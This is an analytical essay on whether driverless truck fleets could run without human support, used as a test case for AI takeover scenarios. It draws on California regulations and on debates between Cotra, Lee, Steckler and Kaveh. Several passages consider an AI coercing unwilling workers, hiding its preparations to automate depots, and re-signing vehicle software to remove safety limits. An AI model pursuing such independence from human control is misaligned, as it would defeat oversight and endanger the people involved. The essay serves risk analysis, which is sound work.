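Money and software cannot stop parts from wearing out, but designers can decide how long a fleet can run without new ones. In the earlier estimates, between 22% and 37% of trucks were still running after five years without new parts, and simpler trucks or more spares would raise those figures. Wear is therefore a deep constraint on running for ever, but its effects in the first few years are largely a design choice.

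### What California's law requires

California requires driverless vehicles to have a communication link, so it is a good test of how much of the dependence comes from law. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the current wording dates from 28 April 2026, when the state adopted its most significant rule changes since first permitting driverless testing and deployment in 2018.

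California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires a company that wants to deploy driverless vehicles to certify that each vehicle has a link through which it can, where applicable, request and receive "remote operations support". The link must also carry the vehicle's location and status. The company needs a system, including a redundant network, that continuously monitors the vehicle and the link while the vehicle operates without a driver. The order applies the same requirement to driverless testing.

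The company must also describe its backups and what the driving system can do if the link fails or gets worse. But the certification doesn't limit how long a vehicle may drive without contact or require it to stop. California therefore requires the link but lets the manufacturer decide much of what happens when it is lost. China's new standard, at least in its drafts, puts more emphasis on the vehicle's ability to cope without remote help. A vehicle could presumably meet both sets of rules.

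California's definitions also require the help to come from people. California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text* (2020) defined a "remote operator" as a natural person with the right class of licence who monitored the vehicle and might also be able to drive it. The 2026 rules distinguish a remote assistant, who gives information or advice, from a remote driver, who steers or brakes in real time. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department changed these definitions to match the industry's SAE standard. Both are still natural persons, and "remote operations support" means help from a human somewhere else, so an AI's answers to the vehicles' questions would not count as this kind of support.

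A separate state law, in force since July 2026, gives people more control over the vehicles. According to FindLaw, the human operator who answers the emergency hotline must be able to immobilise a vehicle or have it move as an official directs. When an emergency official asks, the company has two minutes to tell its fleet to leave or avoid an area. Heavy trucks don't have to carry a two-way voice device for emergency crews, but their operators must still staff the hotline. Lawmakers presumably regard this dependence on people as a benefit, because someone can stop a vehicle that is doing harm.

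Other rules would restrict a fleet that had to improvise. Companies must design their vehicles so they can't drive themselves outside the declared operational design domain. A heavy truck may take an alternate route only if it needs to keep moving for safety, not for a commercial reason. California also bars driverless vehicles from carrying hazardous materials that require a warning placard, which under federal rules include tanker loads of petrol and diesel. A driverless truck therefore can't legally deliver fuel for a driverless fleet in the state.

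Some of these rules also take time to meet. Makers of heavy trucks must complete 500,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before they can apply for commercial deployment, according to the California DMV. Ten trucks that each drove 500 miles a day would finish each phase in 100 days.

Removing the legal reason for a support system often exposes a practical one. An AI that no longer needed a permit could skip the paperwork and the test miles, but without those miles it would know less about how its trucks behave. To remove the limits that companies have built into the vehicles' software, it would have to rewrite that software and sign it with the manufacturer's key. After that, a truck could drive all day without a link, but one that got stuck would still need guidance from somewhere.

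### Do the systems stop when people leave?

The evidence overwhelmingly supports the sceptic's first premise, that driverless fleets depend on support systems that people run. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, gives a stricter measure of this dependence. She calls machines "adequate" in a sector once they can produce any output there, however slowly, without any humans. In her view, removing the people from any major sector has always cut its output to zero.

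Driverless freight seems to fit this pattern. If the depot workers left, every truck between Dallas and Houston would be idle within about four hours, by the earlier estimate. The trucks can do all of the highway driving and still fail Cotra's test, because people and machines each do work that the other doesn't. In her farming example, yields would fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines, but the machines would sit idle without people. The share of the work that machines do is therefore a poor measure of how long they could keep running without people.

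The second premise, that the support systems stop when people withdraw, is much weaker as a general claim. Roads last for years without maintenance crews, and people may keep the grid running for their own use.

Some people may also keep working for an AI after they stop consenting to its control. Cotra argues in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that an AI could keep control while still depending on people. If she is right, the AI could still have the labour it needs to keep its trucks running.

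Unwilling workers are less useful than willing ones, though. A mechanic forced to work for an AI can deliberately leave a wheel nut loose. If 500 depot workers each had a 1% chance of sabotaging something in a given week, the fleet would average five incidents a week. The AI could watch the workers through cameras, but it would also need a way to enforce its orders, which probably means more people or robots at each depot.

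A more accurate premise is that a support system stops when enough of the right workers leave and nobody else wants to keep it going. This supports the sceptic fully if everyone has died, but much less if an AI controls a frightened population.

### Replacing people in time

The sceptic's last premise was that neither the fleet nor an AI running it could replace the missing services before the fleet failed. A more capable AI might do better than today's companies. It could answer the vehicles' requests for help, rewrite the driving software for decaying roads, and direct general-purpose robots. DARPA's off-road programme already claims to rewrite its driving software for new terrain within a day. Alexander (2026) reports in *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, was in early production in November 2026.

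The sceptic can reply that a redesign takes time, parts and workers. An AI can design a depot that runs without people in an afternoon, but somebody has to make, ship and install the robots. If the people who would do this are going to leave, the AI has to get the work finished before they go.

The head start it needs is the time to replace a service minus the time until its loss stops the fleet. The replacement times below are rough guesses for a small fleet with ordinary access to suppliers:

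| What the AI must replace | Time to failure | Time to replace | Head start needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote answers | Minutes | Weeks | Weeks |
| Coupling and loading | Hours | One to three years | One to three years |
| Plugging in trucks | A day or two | Three to twelve months | Three to twelve months |
| Grid power at a depot | A day to six months | Six to twelve months | Up to a year |
| New chips for the trucks | About five years, if the fleet starts large enough | Three to five years or more | None to several years |

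The fleet can run for years without new chips but only for hours without loading. An AI preparing to do without people might therefore need to automate its loading docks first, even though a loading robot is far easier to make than a chip factory. These preparations would also be the hardest to hide, because everyone who works at a depot would see the new machinery.

Companies might do most of the redesign for profit while everyone is still cooperating, which would undercut the reply's assumption that the AI has to arrange it itself. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and equipment makers to race to automate themselves once AI can do the work. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. An AI might then inherit depots that already run almost without people.

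Trucking is a less promising case than chip-making, because margins are thin and trailers need new fittings too. A carrier also has little reason to automate the last few jobs if one low-paid worker can do them all. AI's growth is also creating some physical work before it removes any. Because of AI, the American energy sector will need 500,000 more workers by 2030, according to *America’s energy sector will need 500,000 more workers by 2030* (Burleigh, 2026).

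### Cotra and Lee on the last 1%

In a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee discussed how soon AI systems could do without people entirely. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He also gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's pessimism comes partly from writing about vehicles. Six years earlier, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour, delivered people's lunch. They seemed to work well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and the labour of maintaining the robots held them back, though he admits he can't say exactly why.

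He expects humanoid robots to have the same problem. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is uneconomic even if it can do every task. Durability can matter as much as the rate of production. If factories made 10,000 robots a year and each lasted a week with no repairs, only about 190 would be working at any moment. If each lasted ten years, the number would eventually reach 100,000.

Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, as she believes self-driving cars were. If she is right, better software could make existing robots much more useful. She also asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate once good robots existed and output was doubling every year. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, the total would pass a million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth, ignoring wear. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype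 to 100 million or more robots, so he and Cotra don't differ much about the speed of a production boom, but they disagree about whether today's robots are good enough for it to have begun.

Workers also have tacit knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the thousands of people who know which settings a particular machine needs would be gone.

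Cotra has two answers. Companies will have trained AI systems on this work because automating it is profitable, and AI systems may become good enough at learning to work it out from textbooks and trial and error. The first answer depends on people cooperating while the AI learns. The second depends on mistakes being tolerable, which varies a lot between jobs. A robot that ruined one lidar in five while learning to fit them would need 25% more lidars. A chip factory has hundreds of steps, and one bad setting can spoil weeks of output before anyone finds it.

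Lee's last objection is about tasks that machines can almost do. A robot may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be at that mine for the remaining 1%. Such jobs are scattered around the world, so one small group of people can't do them all.

The same problem affects a truck fleet. By the earlier estimate, 200 trucks on short routes need about 500 workers. If machines did 99% of that work, the remaining 1% would add up to only five full-time jobs. But if it were spread over 20 depots that each needed someone available at any hour, the fleet would need 84 people working 40 hours a week. Automating 99% of the work would then reduce the workforce by only 83%.

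Cotra proposed a weaker milestone than full self-sufficiency, an AI population that a thousand unskilled people could sustain by following instructions through cameras and earpieces. Lee agreed that AI-directed labour could work a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he doubted that people would put up with it. He thought it would take tens of millions of people, which is also Cotra's guess for how many today's AI population would need. Both numbers will remain guesses until researchers do as Cotra proposes and map the whole supply chain, tracking how many people could die without affecting the AIs.

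Lee also suggested a way around one of his own objections. If robots were cheap and reliable but had clumsy hands, people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. This would be easier to try in a fleet than in a whole economy, because a fleet has only a few kinds of truck and depot. Large electrical plugs and sensors that slide out on rails would let a fairly crude robot do work that now needs a mechanic's fingers.

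In her Planned Obsolescence post on milestones, Cotra is more optimistic about the physical work. She writes that AIs that had taken over AI research could probably learn new physical skills from far less data. Reaching adequacy in making chips and power would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate, but Lee sees those two steps as most of the problem.

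*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) is about weapons, but much of its reasoning applies to driverless trucks. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He thinks a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Driverless trucks are easier to take over because they already accept instructions over a network. But they still need people to prepare them before each trip, just as the drones he describes need crews to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

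Steckler accepts that an AI might overcome any single obstacle, but argues that the combination makes the worst scenarios improbable. An AI with an independent 80% chance of overcoming each of ten obstacles would overcome all ten only 11% of the time. But the obstacles in logistics aren't independent. A robot that can connect a hose can probably also connect an air line and open a trailer. If such a robot had an 80% chance of removing five of the ten obstacles together, the overall chance would rise to 26%. So how far the difficulties compound depends largely on whether general-purpose robots work.

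### Chips once, diesel every day

Kaveh (2026) argues in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that writers on AI risk treat the physical world too much like a computer to be hacked. He objects that hauling enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time. The strength of this objection depends on what has to be hauled.

At 72 to a rack, 100,000 AI chips fill about 1,390 racks. Each rack weighs 1.36 tonnes, so together they weigh about 1,900 tonnes. Delivering the racks whole, in trucks that carry up to 20 tonnes, would take 100 loads. Ten trucks making one delivery a day would finish in ten days. The chips then stay where they are. If 5% failed each year, replacing them would take about five more loads a year.

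Powering them is a different kind of job. If each chip uses 1.5 kW, including its share of cooling and networking, which is a fairly low allowance, the site needs 150 MW. Over a day that is 3,600 MWh. A litre of diesel holds about 10 kWh, and a good generator turns about 40% of it into electricity, so the site would burn

3,600,000 ÷ (10 × 0.4) = 900,000 litres a day.

A large tanker carries about 35,000 litres, so the site would need 26 deliveries a day. The fuel needed for two and a half days would weigh as much as all the racks.

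Only seven tankers would be needed to carry the fuel from a terminal 120 miles away. Each could make four round trips a day, allowing two hours per trip for loading and unloading, and together they would burn less than half a percent of the fuel they delivered. But delivering the 26 loads needed each day would take 52 hose connections, one at each end of every trip. Even if a robot succeeded 99.9% of the time, one connection would fail about every 19 days.

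The larger problem is fuel supply. As long as people run the wells and refineries, they can refuse to sell the AI diesel or stop the tankers at the gate. If everyone were gone, the usual American stock of diesel and heating oil would be enough to run this site for about 48 years, but untreated fuel would start to spoil within about a year. Once it spoiled, the site would need a working oil industry or another source of power.

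Solar power would replace most of the daily deliveries with one large delivery at the start. With five hours of full sun a day and the same panel and storage losses as the solar depot, the site would need about 940 MW of panels. At roughly 50 kg per kilowatt, the panels would weigh 47,000 tonnes and take 2,350 truckloads to deliver. Sixteen hours of battery storage would add about 1,100 more. The total is about the same as four and a half months of diesel deliveries, not counting the frames and cables. A week of thick cloud would still force most of the chips to shut down.

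Dependence on daily fuel deliveries is partly a design choice, but the AI would have to make that choice early, because over two million solar panels would have to be made and installed. A hundred robots working day and night, each installing a panel every five minutes, would take about 80 days. The panels and batteries would then wear out over a decade or more, and replacing them would require factories.

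### What driverless operations are evidence of

Aurora's trucks have driven hundreds of thousands of miles, and Waymo's cars give hundreds of thousands of rides a week. This is strong evidence that software can drive in traffic. An AI operating without human help would still have that skill. Empty highways would mostly be easier to drive than the ones the trucks use now, at least until wrecks and potholes accumulated.

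The same miles are almost no evidence of whether a fleet could run independently, because staff were always available. As long as someone charged and loaded the vehicles every day, a fleet that could run alone for a year could have the same record as one that would stop within four hours.

Driving skill still matters because a fleet can't be independent without it. Suppose that to run alone, a fleet must be able to drive, handle cargo, repair itself and supply its own power. If an AI had an independent 50% chance of having each ability, it would have a 6.25% chance of having all four. Knowing for certain that it can drive would double that to 12.5%, but the other three abilities would be as uncertain as before.

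Lee uses driverless cars as a different kind of evidence. About ten years ago, he says, Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and people tried to extrapolate to 99.99%. It turned out to be very hard to predict how long that would take. Robots that load trucks may face a similar delay. Cotra would presumably reply that self-driving cars are specialised machines, whereas she expects general-purpose robots to learn many physical tasks at once, as language models learned coding and conversation together. The history of driverless cars is a good reason to be cautious about forecasts, but it doesn't show which kind of progress robots will make.

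California may soon provide better data. Its new rules define a "vehicle immobilization" for vehicles operating without a driver, and the department has expanded what companies must report each month or quarter. If the reports cover how often someone has to move a vehicle, outsiders could estimate *H*, the average driving time between human rescues, for ordinary days as well as blackouts.

A company could test the rest of the dependence directly by locking the staff out of two depots for a week and counting the loads that arrive. The fleet would pass Cotra's adequacy test if machines put even one load on a trailer, coupled the trailer, hauled it and unloaded it by themselves. No trucking company seems to have published such a trial.
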